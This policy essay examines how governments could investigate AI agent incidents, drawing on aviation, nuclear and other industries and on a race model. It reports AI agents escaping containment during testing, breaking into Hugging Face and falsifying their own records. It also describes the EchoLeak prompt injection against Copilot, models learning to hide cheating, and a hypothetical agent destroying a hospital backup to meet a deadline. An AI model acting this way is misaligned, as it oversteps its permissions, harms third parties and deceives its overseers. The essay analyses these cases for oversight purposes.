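In a September 2026 Guardian article, Arnold and Llerena of LawAI called for a federal investigation board modeled on the NTSB. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes the article at length. The board could demand documents and testimony, examine the AI systems involved, and work with outside specialists such as METR. To protect developers, it would open an inquiry only after a clearly defined trigger and investigate only that incident. The law would shield some confidential information, and one agency would have priority over the rest.

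Developers have reason to want that priority rule. By November, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were all looking into the Hugging Face break-in, according to *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026).

A board can't investigate an event it never hears about, or make anyone act on its findings. GovAI tried to close both gaps with seven recommendations that same September:

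- Developers should have to report near misses as well as harm.
- They should also report incidents during training, testing and internal use.
- Independent investigators should examine the most serious incidents and near misses.
- It should be easier to trace an agent to whoever runs it.
- The law should specify which data developers must preserve.
- Governments should try out safe harbours for developers that report early and candidly.
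- Developers should have to plan how to fix a failure, somebody should check that they do, and the whole industry should get the lessons.

The Hugging Face break-in illustrates several of these. It happened during testing, and OpenAI did not know at first that the agents were its own. The safe harbour will be the hardest to design. NASA's reporting system does not protect pilots in cases of accidents or crimes, so a developer whose agent had broken into another company would be seeking protection that pilots do not get.

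### Joining investigation to the power to order fixes

In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes a three-phase plan that would give a single government agency the power to investigate and to issue orders. Ortega works at Apollo Research, which tests models for developers.

Before releasing a frontier model, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model does not pose an unacceptable danger. One claim might be that the model cannot meaningfully help someone who is not a security expert to attack the power grid. Any event that weakens a claim counts as an incident. If the developer catches a user getting the model's help with an attack on a substation, it must report this even if the attack fails.

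The developer must notify the agency of an incident within 24 hours, and the agency coordinates any emergency response. Once the danger has passed, the agency can examine the model and the developer's documents to find the cause. It can then order every developer with the same weakness to make improvements.

Ortega's definition resembles the way nuclear plants report weakened safeguards. In 2024 a Connecticut plant had to tell the NRC that a secondary containment had been out of action for eight hours, even though nothing else had gone wrong. Ortega's definition would also ease the circularity in California's law, because before releasing a model, developers would already have decided much of what to report.

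But developers could reduce their reporting by making fewer claims. Ortega suggests the agency could review each document before release and insist on broad claims. That would create the conflict Congress tried to avoid in aviation, because after an incident the agency would investigate a document it had accepted. The proposal also covers only publicly released models, although Ortega says it could extend to internal use. As written, it would have missed most of the Hugging Face attack, which an unreleased model carried out.

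### What other industries' reporting systems achieved

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) compared reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that one system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because learning works best without the threat of punishment, while accountability needs compulsory reports and penalties. They suggest that AI may therefore need several systems.

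The best reason to have a voluntary incident reporting system is to collect near misses. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A reporting law that covers only major harm would miss nearly all the incidents the hospital could learn from. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI.

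Copying NASA's system may not be enough. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar programme for rail workers, also run by NASA, but by 2022 only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective. AI developers might be just as reluctant, since they compete fiercely and guard technical details. Airline reporting programmes also had the backing of strong unions, which are rare at AI companies.

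Some evidence supports compulsory reporting too. Wei and Heim cite a study of state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. Consumers' complaints of identity theft fell by about 10%, possibly because companies took more care. Small differences in a definition can apparently change what companies report. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13% in states that closed this loophole.

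The comparison is biased because Wei and Heim chose industries with well-established reporting. They also did not weigh the reporting systems' benefits against their costs.

### A licensing agency

Representative Ro Khanna has suggested an AI agency like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Its designers would first have to decide what needs a licence. If only the release of a model needed one, the review would have come too late in July 2026, when the agents escaped during testing. If training needed one, the agency would have to decide before anyone knew what the model could do.

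Licensing the developer might work better than reviewing every model separately, which could hold up releases for months. The FAA certifies airlines as well as aircraft types, and an airline can change its routes and schedules without a new certificate. An AI agency could similarly approve a developer's methods for containing, monitoring and stopping its agents, then let it train new models under those conditions.

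The conditions could also limit what agents may do. In *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, Singh (2026) calls an agent's freedom to choose how it carries out a task "delegated discretion." The company decides how much of this freedom to grant, so a regulator can hold the company responsible for that decision without fully understanding the model. Singh also notes that OpenAI has backed the FRONTIER Act's provision for mandatory independent verification, and asks what companies must do once evaluators find a problem. A licensing agency could specify this in an order.

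The NRC is a less reassuring model for an AI regulator on cost and measurement. Its rules added to the cost of American reactors, though they were not the main cause of the expense. Nuclear engineers can also estimate how often a valve sticks or a pump fails, but nobody has comparable figures for how often an AI agent works around a restriction. An AI regulator therefore could not yet set a numerical limit on that risk and calculate whether a system meets it.

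### Peer inspection and insurance

Frontier developers have some of the common interest that led reactor owners to found INPO, since a disaster at one could turn the public against the rest. Peer inspection would also make use of scarce specialists, because most people who could judge a developer's safeguards are employed by other developers.

But American power companies in 1979 mostly had local monopolies, so they lost little by showing one another how they ran a plant. AI developers compete for customers and would probably refuse to let a rival's engineers see their training methods. Cooperation could also raise antitrust questions. An AI inspectorate could avoid some of these problems by employing its own staff and looking mainly at containment and security, but it would still have no regulator equivalent to the NRC behind it.

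Insurance could add financial pressure. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion runs a one-in-1,000 risk each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the developer can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $10 million. A precaution that costs $20 million a year and halves the risk would prevent $50 million of expected damage but save the developer only $5 million, so a company that considered only its own losses would not buy it.

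Now suppose the law requires the developer to carry $50 billion of insurance. A premium that matched the risk would be $50 million a year, and the precaution would cut it by $25 million. The developer would then save money by taking the precaution, provided the insurer could tell whether it worked. If the insurer charged the same premium either way, the developer would have little reason to spend money on precautions. Economists call this loss of caution moral hazard.

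Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reviews the economics and recommends a narrow requirement to insure against catastrophes, which ordinary policies tend to exclude. A single specialised insurer would cover the few largest developers, which would preferably own it jointly. Competing insurers have sometimes set premiums too low in order to win customers, and a single insurer would not have that incentive. Trout would also bar a developer from meeting the requirement through an insurer that it owns and that covers no one else.

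Trout works for a company that insures AI, although the company did not fund the research. The nuclear industry gives the idea some support, since its joint insurer receives INPO's reports. But pricing AI insurance would be as hard as pricing reactor insurance was in 1957, because insurers would have no past disasters from which to estimate how likely one is or how much damage it would do.

### The Uber and Tesla inquiries

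The NTSB has already investigated a death involving machine learning, software that learns from examples. On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. In its November 2019 report, the NTSB used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

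| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Changed this to an unknown object and predicted that it would not move |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "unknown" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Returned to "unknown" and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, too close to steer around, and began a one-second delay |
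| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and began to slow down |

Several design choices turned these errors into a fatal crash. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it stopped using the object's past movements, so it kept failing to predict Herzberg's path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to expect pedestrians away from a crossing. They had added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake hard. They had also disabled Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking because they worried that its radar would interfere with their own.

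The board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone. It then asked why Uber had depended so heavily on one person's attention. The company's test division had no dedicated safety manager, had recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and rarely checked whether operators were paying attention. The board listed these failures as contributing factors and attributed them to an inadequate safety culture. It also criticised Arizona for insufficient oversight of testing.

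Nguyen and colleagues warn that an inquiry focused on a model's behaviour instead of management's decisions may end up "building the company's defense for it". Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, similarly wants the government to look for systemic failures. The NTSB's Uber investigation is a useful answer to the warning, because investigators examined the software closely and still traced the death to decisions by managers. Prosecutors, who were looking for a crime, charged the operator but not Uber.

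The same kind of data can also clear the software. In 2026 a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that the car had been on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. But the NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down (Global News, *Tesla driver in fatal Texas crash pressed accelerator 100%, NTSB probe says*), overriding the system (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). People who misuse an AI agent may also blame the agent, and without good records nobody could prove them wrong.

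### The evidence an AI investigator needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods that aviation investigators use to study human error, and identifies three kinds of cause. System factors come from how the developer trained and built the agent. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as a vague instruction, excessive permissions or a web page containing hidden commands. "Cognitive errors" are visible failures to notice something, interpret it, choose a sensible action or carry it out, and the term does not imply that the agent has a human mind.

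Each kind of cause calls for different evidence:

| Evidence | Examples | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Instructions, web pages read, written reasoning, actions, times | What the agent had in front of it and where it went wrong |
| System records and access | Model version, training methods, recent changes, the model itself | Whether an update introduced the fault, and whether the failure recurs in a simulation |
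| Tool records | Permissions, passwords supplied, error messages | What the agent could reach and who let it |

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, illustrates why outsiders need more than a public summary. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private data. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. Public notices describe what could happen, but they do not make clear whether Copilot misidentified the hidden text as a request from its user or identified it correctly and followed it anyway. These faults may need different repairs, and Copilot's logs and reasoning could help to tell them apart.

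Such evidence may not last long. In 2025 Anthropic normally kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years when it detected a violation of its rules. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt out of storage entirely. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping logs longer when an agent does risky work. But keeping logs longer reduces privacy, and hospitals and banks, where a failure could do great harm, may be especially keen to have their data deleted.

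### Whether anyone could explain the failure

An AI model may have no equivalent of the cracked turbine blade that an air accident investigator can examine, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that no engineer set individually. When ChatGPT became excessively flattering after an update in April 2025, OpenAI suspected the cause was a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial.

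Accident boards have explained accidents without finding a software malfunction or accounting for every software decision. MCAS did what Boeing had designed it to do, and the NTSB explained the Uber crash without working out why the software first classified Herzberg as a vehicle. Investigators of AI incidents can also run experiments. Suppose an agent shuts down a simulated network in 60 of 200 runs, but in only 3 of 200 after investigators remove a deadline from its instructions. The deadline was then very probably a cause, even if nobody can trace its effect inside the model. Such experiments work less well if the model behaves differently in simulation or if the original incident is too rare to reproduce.

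Speed is a harder problem, because the NTSB took 20 months to investigate the Uber crash, and a developer might replace a model several times in that period. The NTSB can partly make up for this delay by issuing urgent recommendations, as it did five weeks after the Washington collision. Uber was a party to the inquiry, so it saw the evidence early and changed its software before the final report. Some causes also remain after a model is replaced. OpenAI, for example, could retire every model involved in the July break-in and still have unclear rules about who may stop a test. To study the model itself, investigators would need the developer to keep an exact copy.

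Logs can also be misleading. Ezell and colleagues point out that an agent's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its actions, and that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can teach it to hide the cheating. In the July incident, agents falsified some of their records. Investigators should therefore compare an agent's logs with records it could not alter, such as those of the company it attacked. They also need human witnesses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents.

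### Secrets, scarce experts and open models

The NTSB sees many of Boeing's and Airbus's secrets under rules that restrict what it may publish. Similar rules could address objections developers may have to showing an AI board their training data and methods. The board could examine models on the developer's premises and face penalties for leaks. The public would still have to take some findings on trust, but the board, not the company, could make the final decision about what to remove from published reports.

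Finding staff may be harder than protecting secrets. Few people can investigate a frontier model, and developers pay them far more than a government would. The board could leave routine cases to developers and investigate only the worst, much as the NTSB's members vote on only a handful of reports a year. It could also borrow specialists through the party system, if it had enough experts of its own to check their work.

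Ortega leaves open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, out of the proposal but suggests that a company hosting such a model could be responsible for reporting. Driver-assistance software offers a partial precedent, in which the software is open source but the regulator still has a company to question. According to Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, the federal road-safety regulator has opened an inquiry into comma.ai and its open-source system, openpilot, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11.

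If someone runs a downloaded model on their own computers, there may be no host and no logs. Investigators could still download the model and test it without anyone's permission. But the regulator could not recall the copies, and an order to the original developer would protect only people who chose to install the next version.

### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow made a more general argument against relying on better management. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of work on Three Mile Island, he identified two properties that make a system dangerous. A system is complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily see. It is tightly coupled if one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely disrupts another.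 A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow thought such systems would eventually have serious accidents whatever their managers did.

Extra safety devices might not help, because they add parts that can interact. Management also faces a contradiction, because people close to a complex system need the freedom to deal with surprises, but a tightly coupled system requires everyone to follow a central plan. Perrow concluded that society should abandon nuclear power, though he thought flying could be made safer.

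Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, replied to Perrow by studying what they called high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which ran dangerous systems with few accidents. On a carrier, officers normally give orders by rank, but a junior sailor who sees a hazard can stop a landing. Crews train constantly and win praise for reporting their own mistakes. The Berkeley group argued that people can therefore combine central discipline with local judgement. Scott Sagan tested both theories on the American nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found many close calls in an organisation with most of the recommended features, and sided mainly with Perrow.

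Perrow's theory is difficult to refute, because a system that has had no accident may still have one later. But he said only that accidents were inevitable, not that they had to be frequent, and the large fall in airline deaths shows that they can become much rarer. Wei and Heim conclude from the theory that if severe AI incidents will happen eventually, tests before release are not enough, and governments also need a way to learn from failures.

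AI agents fit Perrow's description well. When OpenAI's agents began exchanging messages, they interacted in a way that nobody had planned and acted far faster than people could review their actions. Developers can loosen the coupling by making an agent wait for human approval before an irreversible step or by giving it access to one system at a time. These limits make agents slower and less useful, so a company under competitive pressure may not adopt them unless its rivals have to do the same.

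### One incident under two systems

In a hypothetical case, a hospital group uses an AI agent to install security updates. One Friday night, the agent has instructions to finish by morning but finds that a sign-in server is blocking an update. It switches the server off and overwrites the backup. Staff at six hospitals cannot open patients' records for three days, ambulances have to go elsewhere, and one patient dies after a delayed transfer. A frontier developer trained the model, a software company built the agent around it, and the hospital group gave it administrator rights.

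Suppose Congress had already set up either an independent board with a separate regulator, as in aviation, or one powerful regulator backed by an industry inspectorate and a joint insurer, as in nuclear power.

| | Aviation-style system | Nuclear-style system |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | The hospitals and both companies must notify the board and preserve the evidence. The board sends a team. The separate regulator decides whether to suspend the agent elsewhere. | The developer notifies the regulator within hours. A resident inspector checks its records, and the regulator can suspend the agent that day. |
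| Day 30 | The board has published the basic facts and an urgent recommendation that no agent should alter a backup without human approval. The regulator may accept or refuse it. | The regulator has set conditions for restarting the agent. The industry inspectorate has privately warned other developers. |
| Day 365 | The board votes in public on the probable cause and can criticise the regulator. The companies and the regulator must answer its recommendations. | The regulator has fined the developer and proposed a new rule. Peer inspectors are checking the same weakness at other developers, and the insurer has raised the developer's premium. |

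The nuclear-style system would probably be faster in the first month, because the agency that understood the problem could also give the order. In the aviation-style system, the regulator might wait for more evidence, as the FAA did after the Lion Air crash. By the end of the year, the aviation-style system would have an advantage, because its separate board could criticise the regulator if it had approved the developer's safeguards without asking about backups, whereas a single agency would have to criticise itself.

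The nuclear-style regulator would also miss some causes of the accident, because it licenses only the developer, while the software company chose the agent's tools and the hospitals gave the agent too much access. A board free to investigate any party could question all three. Congress could combine the two designs by giving the regulator power to suspend an agent immediately and giving an independent board the right to investigate everyone involved, including the regulator.

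Neither system would get the hospitals working again that weekend. For that, the hospitals would need paper forms, staff who had practised using them, and a second backup that the agent could not reach.

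## When disasters lead to lasting reform, and whether an AI disaster would

The hospital example assumed that Congress had already created a board or a regulator. Without one, would a death and three days of chaos persuade Congress to act? The table shows what followed earlier disasters and how soon.

| Trigger | Precursor or earlier warning | What followed, and how soon | Its powers | Did it last? |
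|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash that killed Senator Cutting, 1935 | Complaints about secret crash findings, from 1929 | Air Safety Board, 3 years 2 months | Investigate and recommend | No, abolished after 2 years |
| Grand Canyon collision, 1956 | 65 midair collisions in 1950–55 | Federal Aviation Agency, 2 years 2 months | Binding safety rules | Yes, now the FAA |
| TWA Flight 514, 1974 | A United crew's near miss six weeks earlier | NASA's reporting system, 16 months | Collect reports and send alerts | Yes, with a narrower waiver |
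| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Stuck valve at Davis-Besse, 1977 | INPO, about 9 months | Inspect and rate plants privately | Yes |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Leningrad accident, 1975; control-rod warning, 1983 | Two treaties, 5 months | Duty to report some accidents, without penalties | Yes |
| Fukushima, 2011 | TEPCO's calculation of a 15-metre wave, 2008 | Nuclear Regulation Authority, 18 months | License reactors, or refuse to | Yes |
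| 737 MAX crashes, 2018 and 2019 | Simulator test, 2012; the flight before the first crash | Certification law, 26 months after the first crash | More FAA control over delegated engineers | Yes, so far |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | A flaw Microsoft reportedly knew about | Cyber Safety Review Board, ordered after 5 months | Ask for voluntary answers | No, emptied in 2025 |
| OpenAI agents' break-in, 2026 | Unapproved messages and an outage in the weeks before | No new federal board or regulator after nearly 5 months | – | – |

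The fastest responses had the weakest powers. The treaties, the Cyber Safety Review Board, INPO and NASA's system all came within 16 months, but none of them can fine a company or shut down a reactor. Binding powers took 18 months or more because a legislature had to approve them.

Most of the institutions that lasted had a few things in common. People could see what had gone wrong, at least in outline. After Chernobyl, for example, it was clear that the Soviet Union had stayed silent about the accident, even though the first official account of the explosion was misleading. Someone usually had a plan ready, such as the IAEA's voluntary guidelines or United's reporting scheme. Industry could also have its own reason to support reform, as in 1979, when reactor owners feared that another accident would end their industry. A law or treaty generally made the new arrangement hard to undo.

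There are exceptions to all of this. No law established INPO, but it survives with the help of insurers and the NRC. Roosevelt abolished the Air Safety Board even though a law had established it. Security experts had been proposing a board for software for decades before SolarWinds, but the one created afterwards still lasted less than three years. Congress created the NTSB and the NRC, two of the strongest bodies, while reorganising government departments, rather than in response to any single disaster.

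A list like this also exaggerates how often disasters lead to reform, because people write histories of the ones that did. Suppose 100 disasters happen and ten of them produce a new institution. Someone who studies the ten institutions will find a disaster behind every one and may never hear of the other 90. The table's second column includes a few events like those 90, such as the Leningrad accident and the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, which changed very little until something worse happened.

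### Policy windows and focusing events

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon proposed an explanation of why some problems lead to new policy and others don't. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, summarise it as three streams that usually flow separately:

- **Problems** compete for officials' attention.
- **Policies** are the solutions that specialists have been working on, often for years.
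- **Politics** covers which party is in power, what interest groups want and what officials take to be the public mood.

A policy window opens when a problem has attention, a plan to address it exists, and there is political support for acting. People with a plan then have a short time to get it adopted. After the Hugging Face break-in, the problem had attention and the drafters of the FRONTIER Act already had a plan, but political support was missing because the president and the House leadership opposed new restrictions.

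A disaster can push a problem up the policy agenda, and Kingdon called events that do this focusing events. Thomas Birkland later defined the term more strictly. The event must be sudden and fairly rare, it must do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and the harm must fall on a particular place or group. Policymakers and the public must also learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland called such events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will get.

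The break-in fits this definition quite well, although OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs weeks before anyone in government did. A slower AI disaster might not fit, because if a fault spread through thousands of companies' software over a year, people might not all notice it at once. DeLeo and colleagues found that COVID-19 did not meet most of Birkland's criteria, because it spread worldwide over months and officials knew of it before the public.

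### How often attention leads to change

Birkland's 1997 book compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. According to the online profile *Thomas A. Birkland*, he found that attention to a problem rose with the damage and the news coverage, but that the politics afterwards varied greatly by field. The Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings get a great deal of attention but seldom change the law.

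A disaster can get lawmakers' attention without leading them to prevent the next one. DeLeo and colleagues counted mentions of new diseases in the *Congressional Record* and the *New York Times* in each quarter from 1995 to 2020. COVID-19 had a much larger effect on both than SARS, Ebola or influenza. By the autumn of 2020, Congress had passed 11 laws about it, including a $2 trillion relief package. These laws paid for testing, treatment and economic support, but none was meant to prevent the next pandemic. The study ended during the emergency, so it can't show what Congress learned later, but it is a good reason not to treat new laws as proof that a government has learned from a disaster.

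The broadest test of whether disasters lead to reform covers natural disasters in 85 countries (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021, *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*). Each government had scored its own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 measures, such as early warning and emergency planning. The researchers checked whether countries that had unusually frequent or severe disasters in 2007–2011 improved their scores more by 2011–2015 than other countries did.

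Countries with milder years improved their policies at least as much as countries hit badly by disasters. The link between disasters and better policy was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative. About three-quarters of all the countries improved, so anyone who looked only at the badly hit ones would have seen plenty of apparent reform after disasters.

These scores are limited because governments rated themselves and well-prepared countries had little room to improve. Japan reported almost no change after very heavy losses, even though it replaced its nuclear regulator in the same years. The survey covered natural hazards, so it would have missed that reform. Chile's losses were comparably heavy relative to its own history, but it reported one of the largest improvements, which suggests that a country's politics matter more than the size of the shock.

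None of these studies gives a rate of reform after disasters that could be applied to AI. Boin and 't Hart (2022), in *From crisis to reform?*, conclude from the research that a crisis is neither necessary nor sufficient for reform, though it can help to start it. A single event tends to do less to bring about reform than a series of events. DeLeo and colleagues cite research in which opportunities for reform arose only after people had seen the same problem several times.

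### The contest to explain a disaster

Boin and 't Hart think that whether a crisis leads to reform depends largely on whose explanation wins. People who want to keep things as they are tend to blame outside forces that nobody could have foreseen or controlled, while those who want reform describe the same event as a symptom of a deeper problem. Boin, 't Hart and McConnell add in *Crisis exploitation* that governments and their critics both use a crisis to escape blame, gain political strength and promote policies they already favoured. Blaming the people on duty can also protect a system, as the first Soviet account of Chernobyl showed.

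Within days of the Hugging Face break-in, people were arguing over whether it mattered. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes readers who called it a marketing stunt, or who said that software without intentions was nothing to worry about. The writer, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, replied that a marketing stunt was implausible because OpenAI had lost control of its models and taken days to notice. The writer also argued that an attack on a company's servers is a problem for the company whether or not the attacker has intentions.

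Some companies used the break-in to argue for fewer restrictions. Hugging Face had needed a Chinese model to analyse the attack because American models refused requests that looked too much like hacking. On 27 July Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to promote open AI tools for defence. Platformer saw it mostly as a lobbying effort, but the problem with the American models was real. The incident therefore supported arguments for both tighter and looser control of AI.

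### The hopeful case for warning shots

Many safety researchers had expected governments to act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI". The day after OpenAI's announcement, Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, asked several of them whether the incident was that event. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said it should be "a wake-up call to take loss of control seriously". Peter Wallich, formerly of the UK government's AI Security Institute, said people had often dismissed such warnings as science fiction.

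Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, was more cautious. He doubted that this incident alone would bring regulation, but pointed out that it came a few months after Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials with its ability to find security flaws. This sequence fits the research on repeated events. The Trump administration took office determined to remove AI rules, but in June, after Mythos, it asked developers to voluntarily submit models for testing before release and briefly restricted exports of two Anthropic models.

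After five months, it is also too soon to conclude that the break-in will not lead to reform. Congress passed a law 26 months after the Grand Canyon collision, and another 26 months after the first MAX crash. An AI law passed in September 2028 would come just as quickly, even though the break-in injured nobody.

### Why a warning might not work

People can easily explain away a small incident, and a very large one might leave nobody able to respond. The aviation and nuclear industries learned from terrible disasters that society survived. Some researchers fear that a sufficiently capable AI system could cause irreversible harm the first time it escaped control. If they are right, reform would depend on people noticing and learning from smaller incidents. In July some agents had already falsified parts of their own records, and more capable agents might hide an incident so well that nobody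 learns from it.

Governments may also react quickly to the wrong danger. According to Birkland's profile, the shift in attention after the attacks of 11 September 2001 helped weaken the US government's ability to manage other disasters, which became clear during Hurricane Katrina in 2005. After a major AI cyberattack, Congress could likewise spend years on hacking while the next accident developed in medicine or finance. The reaction to a disaster can also do harm itself. After the Fukushima accident in Japan, the evacuation and the loss of nuclear electricity probably killed more people than the radiation did.

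Competition could also continue after everyone had agreed on the danger, according to a mathematical model of a race in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026).

### A race in which both sides share the loss

Two rivals, such as the United States and China, are each trying to be first to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental work a person can. Tan describes their choice with five quantities:

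- *V* is the value of AGI if it works safely.
- *S* is the share of that value that goes to whoever comes second.
- *p* is the chance that it works safely.
- *D* is the loss that each rival suffers if it causes a disaster.
- *I* is the cost of deploying it.

The rival that goes first can expect (1 − *S*)*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*, and the one that goes second can expect *SpV* − (1 − *p*)*D*. Both face the same expected loss from a disaster, (1 − *p*)*D*, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. The expected gain from going first is therefore (1 − 2*S*)*pV* − *I*.

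Suppose AGI is worth 100, the winner takes everything, the chance of safety is 80%, and deployment costs 10. The last column adds a liability of 400, which only the rival that deployed the system pays if there is a disaster.

| | Disaster costs each side 50 | Disaster costs each side 500 | The same, with a liability of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going first | 80 − 10 − 10 = 60 | 80 − 100 − 10 = −30 | 80 − 100 − 80 − 10 = −110 |
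| Coming second | −10 | −100 | −100 |
| Gain from going first | 70 | 70 | −10 |

In the middle column, going first brings an expected loss of 30, so a developer with no rival would leave the system switched off. But coming second brings an expected loss of 100, so each side still prefers to go first. If each side lost 5,000 in the disaster, the expected losses would be 930 for going first and 1,000 for coming second, which is still a difference of 70.

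Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prize values in which rivals deploy even though they expect a loss. With a disaster cost of 500, the region covers prizes worth between 12.5 and 137.5, and raising the cost to 5,000 moves the upper limit to 1,262.5. A warning shot therefore doesn't slow rivals down if it only persuades both sides that a disaster would be worse than they thought.

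Liability changes the choice between going first and waiting because the side that goes second doesn't pay it. In this example, waiting is the better choice if liability is above 350. Tan recommends setting it at twice the disaster cost, or 1,000 here. The gain from going first would then be −130, which equals the combined expected result for the two sides. Each side would therefore deploy only when deployment was good for both together.

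No company could pay twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and there might be no court left to collect it. Tan therefore suggests that developers pay a deposit, which they lose if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. Because this penalty is certain, it can be much smaller than a liability that is owed only one time in five. In the example, a penalty of 70 would be enough to remove the gain.

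Somebody would still have to collect the penalty from both rivals. If only the United States imposed it, it could make an American developer wait while a Chinese one went ahead.

### How far to trust the race model

The cancellation depends on the assumption that if one side waits, the other will deploy. If each side instead trusts the other to wait, and neither gains or loses anything while both do, each chooses between 0 for waiting and −30 for deploying, so both wait. If the loss from the disaster were only 50, going first would be worth 60, and they would race despite their trust. The size of the disaster therefore matters in this version, with both sides racing if the loss is below 350 and waiting if it is above.

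Tan acknowledges a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which cooperation becomes stable once the harm from a disaster outweighs the advantage of going first. The model describes rivals deciding whether to start racing, while Tan assumes they have already started. A warning shot might therefore help if it came early, or if each side could reliably check what the other was doing. Tan adds that checking could backfire near the end of the race, because a rival that saw it was about to lose might rush out an unsafe system.

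The assumption of equal losses suits human extinction better than an accident on the scale of a reactor meltdown. If the responsible developer lost 500 in a disaster and its rival lost only 100, going first would still be worth −30, but coming second would be worth −20, so the rival would wait. After a real accident, the developer at fault would probably face lawsuits and lose customers, so it already has some of the private liability that Tan wants to create. The extent of that liability depends on the courts and on how much money the developer has to lose.

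The model also assumes that the winner takes nearly all of the prize. If the runner-up got at least 44% of it, there would be no gain in the example. Several companies sell advanced models today, so the assumption of a single winner is a forecast about AGI.

People can also learn from a warning shot that failure is more likely, not just more costly, than they thought. If both sides cut their estimate of the chance of safety from 80% to 50%, the gain from going first falls from 70 to 40, which weakens the race but doesn't end it. But if each side believes that only the other is careless, a warning shot intensifies the race. A developer that puts its own chance of safety at 80% and its rival's at 70% would see a gain of 120 from going first, and a larger disaster would make it hurry more.

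Tan has not tested the model against past races, and nobody knows the real values of its quantities. The model is most useful for showing what a warning shot would have to change. Fear of a disaster may not be enough if the rivals' payoffs stay the same. Tan agrees that a warning shot could work if it led governments to impose liability or make the rivals share the prize.

### Acting before or after a disaster

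If a warning may come too late or have no effect, governments have a reason to build institutions before a disaster. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that waiting for proof of harm can prevent that proof from being collected. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, Microsoft corrected the behaviour but never published a report on the cause. A clean record can also mislead, as it did with *Challenger*, which completed nine successful flights before it was destroyed on its tenth.

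Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation. That history is a reason to ask who benefits from waiting, but it doesn't prove that everyone who asks for evidence about AI is stalling. They propose that governments begin with rules that produce evidence, and they list 15 goals for such rules.

The people they criticise have a reasonable worry that governments will regulate AI without enough evidence about its risks. In their book *AI Snake Oil*, Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote that nobody has past data for estimating the risk of AGI, and that governments should not act on speculative figures. Martin Casado, a technology investor, wanted to know what dangers AI adds to those of ordinary computer systems before anyone wrote new rules. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked for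 rules "rooted in science and fact".

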